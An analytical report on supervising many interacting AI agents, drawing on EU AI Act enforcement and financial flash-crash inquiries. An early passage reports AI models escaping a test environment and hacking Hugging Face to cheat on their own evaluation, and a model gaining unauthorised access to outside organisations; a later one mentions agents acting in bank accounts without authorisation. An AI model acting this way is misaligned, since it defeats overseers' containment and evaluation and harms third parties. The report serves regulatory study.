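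The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler writes that providers with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. These channels partly meet the demand for reports from outsiders, but the draft guidance on Article 73 still provides no route for such reports.

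Two incidents that summer dominated the early work. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on their own evaluation. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, a Commission spokesman said the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control.

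Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked follow-up questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three non-profits argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them.

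It is unclear how far the Act covers such incidents. Some lawyers say that its research exemption excludes testing before release. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that the duty may not cover future incidents. (Herbosch is a member of the scientific panel.) The exemption should matter less for populations, which mostly form after companies release their agents.

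In both incidents, one company had lost control of its own models. The known questions concern containment, monitoring and outside evaluation, not how different companies' agents affect each other, so the first months of enforcement provide little evidence of whether the AI Office could detect a population risk. The Office may still take up the topic, since in November the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed AI agents as a possible subject for its advice.

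Responsibility for supervision is also divided. According to a Commission press release reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as those built into very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most others. If the ten ranking agents ran on another company's model, the AI Office would supervise the model while national authorities supervised the agents.

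### Which unit other regimes regulate

| Regime | Unit | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI (2026) | An organisation that deploys agents | Voluntary advice on limiting and overseeing them |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A developer of the most advanced models | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A large developer of such models | Much the same, with faster incident reports |
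| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | A large developer of such models | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU Digital Services Act | A very large online platform or search engine | Assess and reduce risks across the whole service, with annual independent audits |

Nugteren notes that Singapore's framework states that one agent's mistake can quickly cascade to others. An organisation that follows the framework can take this risk into account in its own multi-agent system, but it has no control over a supplier's or competitor's agents.

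The three American laws focus on the developer, a unit larger than one product but smaller than a population. California's definition of catastrophic risk also contains the assumption that Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticise in the EU's draft guidance. It covers a frontier model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident". The same total damage would not count if many companies' agents caused it in small amounts over a year.

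The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring an assessment of a whole population of agents. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must examine risks from the design of their service and from the way others use it, including automated manipulation. They must also consider risks to users' rights, including the right to a high level of consumer protection. A large marketplace might therefore have to assess whether its sellers' pricing agents together keep prices high, even if each agent is lawful and none belongs to the marketplace.

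The Digital Omnibus links this regime to the AI Act. When an AI system is part of a very large platform, the platform's risk assessment and audit become the "first point of entry" for assessing that system, so assessment under EU law already starts with the whole environment in which the system operates. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act.

This approach needs a platform large enough to qualify. If the 200 employers all took applications and recorded their decisions on one very large jobs site, the site's risk assessment might find the 50 people whom every employer rejected. If the employers used their own websites, no platform would have the data.

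## What did the flash crash inquiries find?

Exchanges keep detailed records, so financial regulators have been able to study failures among many companies' automated programs more closely than regulators in most other fields. Their best-known inquiry concerns the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share indices that were already down about 4% for the day fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures, investigated together. Their chairs announced the staff's joint report on 1 October in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010).

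The trading programs were far simpler than AI agents, but together they formed a population.

### The crash, minute by minute

According to the joint report, the crash began in E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. E-minis trade on an exchange run by CME Group in Chicago, and each contract was worth about $55,000 at the time.

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a fund manager began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The joint report does not name the firm. Many news reports identified it as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

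The manager used a program that kept selling at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took. On 6 May, it sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. When the same firm had sold a similar amount some months earlier, it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, using a combination of manual trading and programs that considered price and time.

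The early buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. The joint report places only 16 of more than 15,000 accounts in this group. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then cut it by about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. The price fell about 3% in those four minutes. In reducing their holding, they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, because they were constantly buying as well as selling.

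All this trading raised the market's volume, so the large seller's program sold faster. Suppose the program sold 100 contracts and other traders resold each of them ten times within the minute. Even with no other trades, the volume would be 1,100 contracts, and the program would sell 9% of that, or 99 contracts, in the next minute.

The steepest fall came in the 15 seconds from 2:45:13, when the price dropped another 1.7%. High-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in that time, about 49% of the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The joint report compares this to passing a hot potato. By then, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to about 1,050 contracts, worth $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

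At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The large seller's program kept running until about 2:51 under the same rule it had followed during the crash, and sold about 40,000 contracts as the price recovered. The price could rise despite these sales because other traders had changed their behaviour.

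Meanwhile, a second crisis had developed in individual shares. Many firms that normally offered to buy and sell shares ran systems that paused automatically after a sharp price move so staff could check what was happening. When many of them paused at once, the only prices left for some customers' orders were "stub quotes", placeholders that nobody expected to trade at. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

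Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities because their prices were at least 60% away from those at 2:40. A sale at half the 2:40 price stood, and the seller was not compensated.

### Was the large seller to blame?

CME Group (2010) defended the seller in a statement on the day the joint report came out. It called the sale a legitimate hedge that made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. It added that the seller made less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes before the low, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising.

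The last figure agrees with the joint report, in which the program sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts before the low. The 1.3% is based on a total of 5.7 million contracts, and would be 1.5% with the joint report's total of 5.09 million. The figure of under 5% is also plausible, because the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume. If volume almost doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume is less than 5% of the new.

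But net sales are a better measure of the seller's influence than total volume, since much of that volume was the same contracts passing back and forth. From 2:32 to 2:45, traders who were reducing their holdings, rather than trading in and out, sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those increasing their holdings bought about 50,000. The large seller accounted for 35,000 of the net sales, or over 40%. Without that seller's contracts, the buyers' net purchases would have exceeded the remaining net sales, though some of those buyers might have stayed away if the price had not been falling. CME Group also had an interest in the answer, because it ran the market where the selling took place.

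High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-mini trade to compare how these traders behaved on 6 May and on the three days before. Their pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. This is strong evidence against a malfunction in their programs, but they could still have contributed to the crash. A trader that always sells once it holds a few thousand contracts does little harm when others want to buy, but on 6 May few did, so the same habit added to the selling.

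In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the link between the Chicago and New York markets broke, so the large seller had to rely on buyers in one market. Investors can buy the S&P 500 as a future in Chicago or as shares and funds in New York. Arbitrageurs keep the prices together by buying wherever it is cheaper and selling wherever it is more expensive, which lets a seller in Chicago indirectly reach buyers in New York. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, prices drifted apart across trading venues just before the crash, and the shares where this happened first were also the first to crash.

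That order of events suggests that the broken links were a cause but doesn't prove it, because shares with few buyers might have been quicker both to drift apart and to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

Menkveld and Yueshen also differ from the joint report on the effect of arbitrage between markets. In the joint report, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares, which spread the fall from Chicago to New York. Menkveld and Yueshen treat the same traders as absorbing the shock. Both accounts can be right at different moments, since arbitrage spreads the selling over more buyers while it works and leaves the seller isolated when it stops.

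A fourth explanation appeared in April 2015, almost five years after the crash, when US authorities charged Navinder Sarao with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead others about supply and demand. Sarao traded E-minis from home in London. On 6 May 2010, he kept large sell orders, worth up to about $200 million, just above the market price for more than two hours. His program changed them thousands of times so that they would not trade. Prosecutors said this contributed to the imbalance between buyers and sellers. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

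Sarao's guilt doesn't settle what caused the crash. He switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest fall, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. His orders may have made a nervous market more fragile, but they are a weak explanation for its collapse at 2:45. CME Group responded to the charges by repeating that the futures market had not caused the crash.

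The evidence therefore best supports the account that the large sale started the steep fall and other traders' reactions turned it into a crash. There is less evidence on how much the broken links contributed.

### Would a stricter unit test have prevented it?

A ban on programs that ignore price would probably have spread the sale over a longer period and avoided this crash. But an ordinary test might not have given regulators a reason to ban these programs. Developers commonly test a trading program by replaying a past day's market data. In a replay, the other traders' volume is fixed, so a program that follows volume sells at a steady 9% of it and never speeds up in response to its own effects.

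The high-frequency programs would have passed too, because they did on 6 May what they did every day. The systems that paused share trading might even have scored higher, since stopping when prices look wrong is prudent for a single firm. Only a test of many such firms together would have shown that nobody would be left to buy if they all paused.

Single-firm rules could still have removed some of the harm. If exchanges had not accepted stub quotes, nobody could have sold a share for a cent. In its 2010 statement, CME Group asked for a ban on stub quotes and for brief automatic pauses in every market. A pause acts on the whole market, so testing individual programs cannot replace it.

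### US Treasury bonds, October 2014

Later crashes had less obvious triggers. On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., with no major news during that time. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so this was a sudden jump in price. The SEC, the CFTC, the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed and the Treasury investigated jointly and published their findings in *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (U.S. Department of the Treasury, 2015).

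The staff found several contributing factors but no single cause. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, and the firms that usually offered to buy and sell had already become more cautious. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, the quantity on offer shrank while trading surged, as banks and specialised trading firms reacted to the volatility. Each firm was limiting its own risk, which left less on offer for everyone else. The staff called their findings preliminary and could not explain why trading volume was so high, according to a law firm's article on JD Supra.

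The inquiry identified no faulty program, so stricter tests of individual programs would have had nothing obvious to catch. Fortune's *Treasury traders will trade with themselves, when no one else will* (2015) reports an unusual amount of self-trading, in which one firm is both buyer and seller. This can happen when two of a firm's programs trade with each other and neither detects that the other belongs to the same firm. The firm controls both programs, so it can test them together and block such trades. That would test a multi-agent system, but not the reactions between firms.

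### Sterling, October 2016

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar and soon regained most of the loss. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) puts the fall at nearly 10% within about 40 seconds, based on data from one trading platform. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, published the official account, *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017). The report attributes the fall to a combination of factors, above all the time of day, when few people were trading, and mechanisms that made the fall larger.

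BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) identifies two sources of selling. Banks that had sold options on the pound sold pounds to hedge, and the pound's fall triggered stop-loss orders, which sell once the price reaches a set level. In the speech *Market Functioning*, Salmon (2017), the Bank of England's head of markets, said that both people and programs had withdrawn in response to the unexpected moves, and described the event as having no clear trigger.

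The automatic pause that had helped in 2010 may have made the fall in sterling worse. BIS's investigators found that sterling futures in Chicago stopped trading during the fall, and that some firms which relied on futures prices then stopped quoting sterling in other markets. A pause in one market is less useful when other markets stay open and rely on its prices.

It is unclear whether a unit test would have helped, because the investigators could not fully separate a fault from an interaction. The Independent reported that they found no hard evidence of a typing error by a trader but could not rule one out. Their report did not discuss individual firms, although regulators had reportedly been looking at a Citigroup trader in Japan, according to The Irish Times' *What caused October’s sterling flash crash?*. Citigroup said that its trading operations had functioned appropriately. Each stop-loss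 order would have passed a strict test, since such an order is only meant to sell at the chosen price.

### A typing error at Citigroup, May 2022

The clearest fault in a single firm occurred on 2 May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units, creating an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the firm £27.8 million, and its *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order through the firm's systems.

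At 8:56 a.m., a pop-up showed the trader 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible. The trader overrode every warning that allowed it. Limits that nobody could override stopped $248 billion, and further checks stopped $7 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to a program that divides an order into small pieces and sells them over the day. Other controls suspended many of those pieces, but the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries by the time the trader noticed and cancelled the rest at 9:10. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was down just over 4% from the previous day's close.

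A stricter check on Citigroup alone would almost certainly have prevented this. Its New York desk had applied a hard limit to the total value of a basket of shares since 2013, but its London desk had none. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which fined Citigroup a further £33.9 million, found that such a limit would have stopped the whole order (*Final Notice*, 2024).

The same notice criticises Citigroup for testing its trading systems one at a time and never following an order from one system to the next and out to an exchange. The program that split up the order seems to have worked as designed, so testing it more thoroughly on its own would have done little good. A test of the whole chain would have been useful, and Citigroup could have run one because it controlled every part.

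The typing error doesn't fully explain the size of the fall, however. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion across 13 countries, less than the roughly $1.9 billion that the large seller in 2010 had sold by the time the market reached its low. It was a public holiday in Britain, which may have left fewer buyers than usual, and other firms' programs may have sold or withdrawn as prices dropped. The FCA writes only that the sales "coincided" with the fall. Its notice concerns one firm's conduct, so it doesn't examine how the rest of the market reacted. A limit at Citigroup would have prevented these sales, but markets that can fall 4% after sales of this size would still be vulnerable to another trigger.

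### What the investigators needed

| Event | Main evidence | Time until the official findings |
|---|---|---|
| US shares and futures, 2010 | Trades and quotes for shares; futures trades by account | 12 days for a preliminary report, almost five months for the joint report |
| US Treasury bonds, 2014 | Non-public data from the bond and futures markets | Nine months |
| Sterling, 2016 | High-frequency platform data; information from traders | 14 weeks |
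| Citigroup, 2022 | One firm's orders, alerts and controls | Two years, including the enforcement process |

More data did not always explain the crash better, because prices and times do not show who made the trades. For the first report on the 2010 crash, CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the SEC analysed trades in over 19 billion shares and the best quotes for more than 7,800 securities on each exchange, millisecond by millisecond. Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* (2010) still found the result "not very illuminating".

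The futures records were more useful than the share records because they linked every trade to an account. Investigators could pick out the large seller, group the other accounts by how they traded, and see that contracts were circulating among a few fast firms. Shares traded on many venues, and no single record covered all of them and identified the customers. US regulators later ordered the industry to create one.

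The Sarao case shows that investigators also need records of cancelled orders and a way to connect those orders to one person. Spoofing works through orders that never result in a trade, so a record of completed trades leaves it out.

The identifiers and logs that Nugteren proposes would give an inquiry into AI agents some of the same records, but the logs would also need timestamps from a shared clock and a record of requests and offers that did not lead to a deal. A marketplace that hosts its sellers' agents could keep many of these records, as the Chicago exchange did. Where agents deal with each other directly, investigators would first have to work out which companies held the logs. Even the Treasury inquiry, with five agencies and confidential data from markets they already supervised, took nine months and did not attribute the event to any one cause.

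## How are trading algorithms supervised, singly and together?

Regulators supervise trading algorithms in three layers. Each firm must test and control its own algorithms. Each trading venue (an exchange or similar platform) must be able to handle the orders all its members send. Other safeguards, such as trading halts, apply to a whole market. Only the first layer resembles certification, and firms largely carry it out themselves.

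These rules already cover AI agents that investment firms use to trade. Under EU law, trading is algorithmic when a computer sets details of an order, such as its price, timing or size, with little or no human involvement. This definition applies whether the computer runs a simple formula or a language model, and whether or not the AI Act classes the system as high-risk.

### What each firm has to check

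The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to set out how it will develop and test an algorithm before using or substantially updating it. The firm must test the algorithm away from the live market, and someone designated by senior management must authorise its use. The algorithm must behave as intended, keep working in stressed markets and not contribute to disorderly trading. At first, the firm may run it only within preset limits, for example on the number and value of its orders.

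The requirement not to contribute to disorder goes further than the AI Act's robustness requirement because it covers the algorithm's effect on the market as well as how well the algorithm copes with market conditions. But a firm has to judge that effect without access to its competitors' algorithms.

Every year, the firm also assesses all its trading algorithms, including any bought from another company. Its risk managers write a report, which senior management approves. As part of this assessment, the firm stress-tests its own systems with twice the highest message traffic and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Such a test can reveal a system that breaks down under load. The trading agent in the earlier example would pass, because it pushes the price down by only 0.02% after a 1% fall, even though 50 such agents could cause a crash.

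The regulation also requires firms to have a "kill functionality" that lets them withdraw all or some of their orders immediately. This stops a faulty program from doing more damage, but in a falling market it can also remove buyers, as the pauses of 2010 did.

In the United States, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. A broker must block any order that exceeds preset credit or capital limits or that looks like a mistake in price or size. It must apply these checks to its customers' orders as well as its own, and its chief executive certifies the controls each year. The limits apply to each broker separately. If 50 brokers each allow $100 million of selling, together they can sell $5 billion without any of them breaking its limit. That is more than the $4.1 billion sale that started the steep fall in 2010.

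### What each venue has to check

A companion law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), covers venues. A venue's systems must be able to handle at least twice the highest number of messages per second on record. The venue must also be able to throttle orders, capping how many it accepts per second. A similar limit would have helped the agents that slowed down a booking website, because it would have applied to all of them and no provider would have had to put its own customers at a disadvantage.

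Venues must also have mechanisms to halt or constrain trading when prices move too sharply. They publish their general arrangements but can keep the exact settings private, which presumably makes it harder to trade ahead of a halt.

A venue hosts all its members' algorithms, so it seems the natural place to test them together. The regulation requires venues to offer members a simulated market that includes disorderly conditions, but members do not have to use it. They must certify that they have tested their algorithms against disorder and explain how. A recital that the FCA reproduces in its handbook treats this declaration as sufficient, and the venue does not have to check whether the method was adequate or what the test found.

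So the law requires a trading venue to provide a test environment and keep a file of declarations. A venue could in principle conduct a population audit by inviting all its members to run their algorithms in the test environment on the same day. The regulation doesn't require this, and firms that guard their strategies from competitors might refuse.

### What restrains the whole market

Since 2013, US exchanges have applied price bands to individual shares, and nobody can trade outside them. For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes, and it is wider towards the end of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses on every exchange for at least five minutes.

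A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or slows activity across a whole market or platform when a set limit is crossed. The main American one stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. A second 15-minute halt follows at 13%, and at 20% the market closes for the day. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones, so that year's flash crash did not trigger it.

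The EU has no equivalent market-wide halt. Each venue sets its own limits, so a share can keep trading on one venue after another has paused it.

The third American safeguard is the consolidated audit trail, which the SEC ordered in 2012. Exchanges began reporting to it in 2018 and brokers in 2020. The trail records orders, cancellations and trades in shares and options across all US venues and links them to individual accounts. It would have helped those investigating the 2010 crash, but it doesn't cover futures, where the crash began, so an inquiry would still have to combine data from two regulators.

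| Layer | Main safeguards | Who or what they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Tests, order limits, kill functionality, yearly self-assessment | One firm's algorithms, or one broker's orders |
| Venue | Capacity, throttles, declarations of testing, local halts | Everyone trading on one venue |
| Market | Price bands, market-wide halts, audit trail | Everyone trading the same shares, on any venue |

No authority certifies that the algorithms trading US shares are safe together. Instead, controls at the venue and market levels limit how far prices can move before people have time to intervene. Because a halt applies to everyone who is trading, regulators do not have to define which algorithms belong to the population, which is one of the main difficulties of certifying one.

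### Supervising firms and supervising the system

Regulators use microprudential supervision to assess whether each firm could survive a shock, and macroprudential supervision to assess how all the firms' responses would affect the financial system.

Suppose a stress test of 20 funds assumes that bond prices have fallen by 10%. Each fund plans to raise cash by selling $1 billion of bonds at the new price, and each passes, so the supervisor of any one fund could truthfully report that its plan was sound. But if the shock happened, the funds would together try to sell $20 billion at once, and the price would fall well below the one in the test.

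The Bank of England has tried to account for how firms react to one another. In an exercise that ended in 2024, it described a market shock to about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms and asked how each would respond. It then worked out the combined effect of their answers and asked them again. Some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make. The exercise was a population audit of firms, based on people's descriptions of what they would do, and it found an inconsistency that could not be seen by examining any one firm's plan.

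### Measuring one firm's share of the danger

Macroprudential supervisors also want to know which firms endanger the system most. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, proposed a measure called Delta-CoVaR, which builds on value at risk, the measure of loss that banks commonly use. For firm *i*, it is

ΔCoVaRᵢ = (system's value at risk when firm *i* is in distress) − (system's value at risk when firm *i* is at its median)

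A firm is "in distress" when its loss equals its own value at risk, and "at its median" when it is having a typical week.

Suppose the system's weekly gains and losses follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2%, and have a correlation of 0.6 with the firm's results. In a typical week for the firm, the system has a 1% chance of losing more than 3.7%. In a week when the firm has its own one-in-a-hundred loss, the system has a 1% chance of losing more than 6.5%. The firm's Delta-CoVaR is the difference between these two losses, 2.8 percentage points.

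Delta-CoVaR can reveal a danger that a measure of the firm alone would miss. When results follow a bell curve, a firm's Delta-CoVaR depends on how closely its results move with the system's, not on how volatile its own results are. A cautious firm that always loses money at the same time as everyone else can therefore score higher than a reckless one that fails at random.

Adrian and Brunnermeier also point out that if a large firm split into many identical small ones, each would have the same Delta-CoVaR, in percentage terms, as the original. A supervisor who looked only at size would consider each one harmless. Supervisors could likewise use the measure to identify each trading agent that shares a model with others as part of a herd.

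But the measure cannot show that a firm caused the system's losses. One firm's forced sales might push down the price of an asset that a second firm merely holds. Both firms have the same Delta-CoVaR if their results are equally correlated with the system's. Adrian and Brunnermeier describe it as a statistical measure, not a causal one. A supervisor might use it to decide which firms should hold more capital, but it would be weak evidence in a dispute about who should pay for a crash.

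The scores also do not add up to the total risk. Ten firms like the one above would have a combined Delta-CoVaR of 28 points, while the system's ordinary value at risk is 4.7%. Much of each score reflects a danger the firms share, so dividing that danger among them requires another rule.

The measure is also hard to apply to AI agents in practice, because supervisors estimate it from years of market prices, which a newly released agent doesn't have. If the provider then changes the model, the old data may be of little use in assessing the new agent.

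### Do the safeguards work?

Firm-level controls have stopped many errors, including most of Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022, but they depend on firms applying them properly. In August 2012, a year after Rule 15c3-5 took effect, the US broker Knight Capital failed to install new code on one of its eight servers. Old code on that server sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Knight had limits for parts of its business, but none automatically stopped these orders when its total position grew too large. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the first case under the rule.

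The price bands faced their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when US shares plunged at the opening after a slump in China. The SEC staff's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) counts 1,278 trading halts in 471 securities that day. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share.

Arbitrageurs normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but to do this they need to know what the holdings are worth. That morning, many shares had not started trading or had halted, so some traders could not value the funds confidently and held back. At their lowest points, one fund tracking the S&P 500 had fallen by 7.8% and another by 26%. The index fell by just over 5%, so the market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger.

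Each halt might have been sensible for the security concerned, but hundreds of them at once removed prices that other traders relied on. Delayed openings had the same effect, so the halts were not the only cause. Still, the day showed that a safeguard can itself cause interaction effects, as the pause in sterling futures may have done in 2016. The exchanges later changed how halted securities resume trading.

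A trading halt may also hasten the fall it is meant to stop. If traders expect the market to close at a 7% loss, those who need to sell may hurry to do so at 6%. Economists call this the magnet effect. In a model by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, 2024), a downside circuit breaker makes prices more volatile and raises the chance that they reach the threshold.

China's experience fits the model. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. Prices hit both limits that day. On 7 January, they hit the second limit about two minutes after trading resumed from the first halt, and the authorities suspended the breaker the next day. But the market was already falling for other reasons, and the gap of only two percentage points between the limits gave sellers a strong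 reason to rush.

The American circuit breaker, whose thresholds are much further apart, worked better. It halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and each time prices stayed above the second threshold. An industry working group that reviewed those days found no evidence of a magnet effect. Four days in one crisis are limited evidence, but together with China's experience they suggest that a breaker's design matters more than whether a market has one.

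A trading pause can be useful without calming the market. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) examines pauses in individual shares on Nasdaq. The pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find an appropriate price, but volatility and trading costs were higher afterwards. The possibility of a pause also changed how traders behaved beforehand. A regulator therefore couldn't judge a circuit breaker for AI agents only by replaying old data, because the agents might act differently if they knew trading could be paused.

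### Why Regulation AT failed

In 2015, the CFTC, the US futures regulator, proposed making firm-level supervision much stricter. Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) would have required some automated traders to register, follow detailed rules on testing and risk controls, and keep their source code available to the authorities. The original proposal would have let the CFTC and the Department of Justice inspect the code without a subpoena.

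Trading firms objected that their code was their most valuable secret and that a leak or theft could ruin them. They also called the rules expensive and too prescriptive. A revised proposal in 2016 covered fewer firms and required the commissioners' approval before staff could demand code, but the opposition continued. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020, rejecting both access to source code and the detailed requirements. Heath Tarbert, its chairman, preferred general principles that could adapt as technology changed.

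The replacement, which the CFTC adopted that December, places the main duty on exchanges instead of traders. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruption from electronic trading. They must also apply risk controls to orders before they are executed, and report significant disruptions. The replacement probably changed little in practice, since the CFTC believed that exchanges were already dealing with most of these risks.

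An authority would also learn less from an AI agent's source code than from an older trading program's. Much of an agent's behaviour comes from its underlying model, which another company may own and which nobody can understand by reading the agent's code. The authority would learn more by running the agent, ideally alongside other agents.

### What financial authorities said about agents in 2026

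In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, addressed these problems more directly than most regulators. She said in June that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She also said that agents responding alike to the same trigger could worsen a fall in prices. In her view, the question is now both whether firms can use their models well and whether the system can "observe and contain" the resulting behaviour.

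Breeden suggested examining whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives, and whether markets need safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches in case faulty AI models cause a crash. Such objectives would be required of each agent, while a market-wide switch would act on the population.

A switch that stopped only one faulty model would be harder to build than an ordinary circuit breaker, because someone would have to know which orders came from that model. EU transaction reports identify the algorithm responsible for a trade, but not the underlying model. Stopping every agent that used the model could remove buyers as well as sellers.

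The Bank had begun work on this before the speech. In April, Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could worsen sell-offs. The Bank is also working with the BIS and Germany's central bank on simulations to find which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

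US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised similar concerns in November in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr said that traders using a few models trained on overlapping data might react similarly to news, and that a flaw in those models could disrupt markets more widely. He agreed with Breeden that autonomous trading with generative AI was not yet common, so neither was describing a crash that agents had already caused.

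Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) also reports that 87% of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. This supports Barr's concern less than it seems to, because the worries Reuters lists from the survey are cyberattacks, complicated financing and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint, none of which requires trading agents to interact.

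Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three US regulators were asking individual banks about their use of advanced models, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. If the regulators compared the answers, they could learn how many banks relied on the same models, which no bank could find out alone.

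The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, recognises that AI systems can create risks collectively, but it mainly advises individual firms. Its June draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that shared models could make institutions act alike and worsen market stress, and that several agents may interact in unanticipated ways even without colluding. The draft's 12 voluntary practices are for each institution to apply to its own governance, systems and suppliers.

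The final guidance, published in October, recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The guidance also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals unexpectedly.

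Approval triggers make sense for one firm, but they could cause trouble if many firms chose similar ones. Suppose 40 firms' agents are buying shares in a falling market, and each must ask for approval once the price has dropped 3%. All 40 would stop buying at the same moment, much as many firms' systems did in 2010. Firms could reduce this danger by using different triggers or by letting agents continue with smaller trades while they wait. Breeden doubts that a person can realistically approve everything agents do.

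ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, had earlier said that existing law applies whatever technology a firm uses. In a 2024 statement on AI in services for retail investors, it reminded firms that they remained fully responsible for decisions made with AI. This makes each firm responsible for its own agent but leaves open who is responsible for the combined effect of many agents. Breeden wants authorities to keep asking whether such technology-neutral rules are sufficient, since nobody wrote them with autonomous agents in mind.

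Barr also worries about agents that manage customers' bank deposits rather than trade on an exchange. They might detect a better interest rate or signs that a bank was in trouble, and move the money before the bank or its regulators could respond. Major banks told Barr that they had already found agents trying to act in retail accounts without proof that the customer had authorised them. The three layers offer little protection here, because households are not regulated trading firms and deposits do not pass through a venue that could pause withdrawals from every bank. Deposit insurance removes one reason to withdraw insured deposits, but an agent looking for a higher interest rate would move them anyway.

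## What does ecological risk assessment teach about testing at scale?

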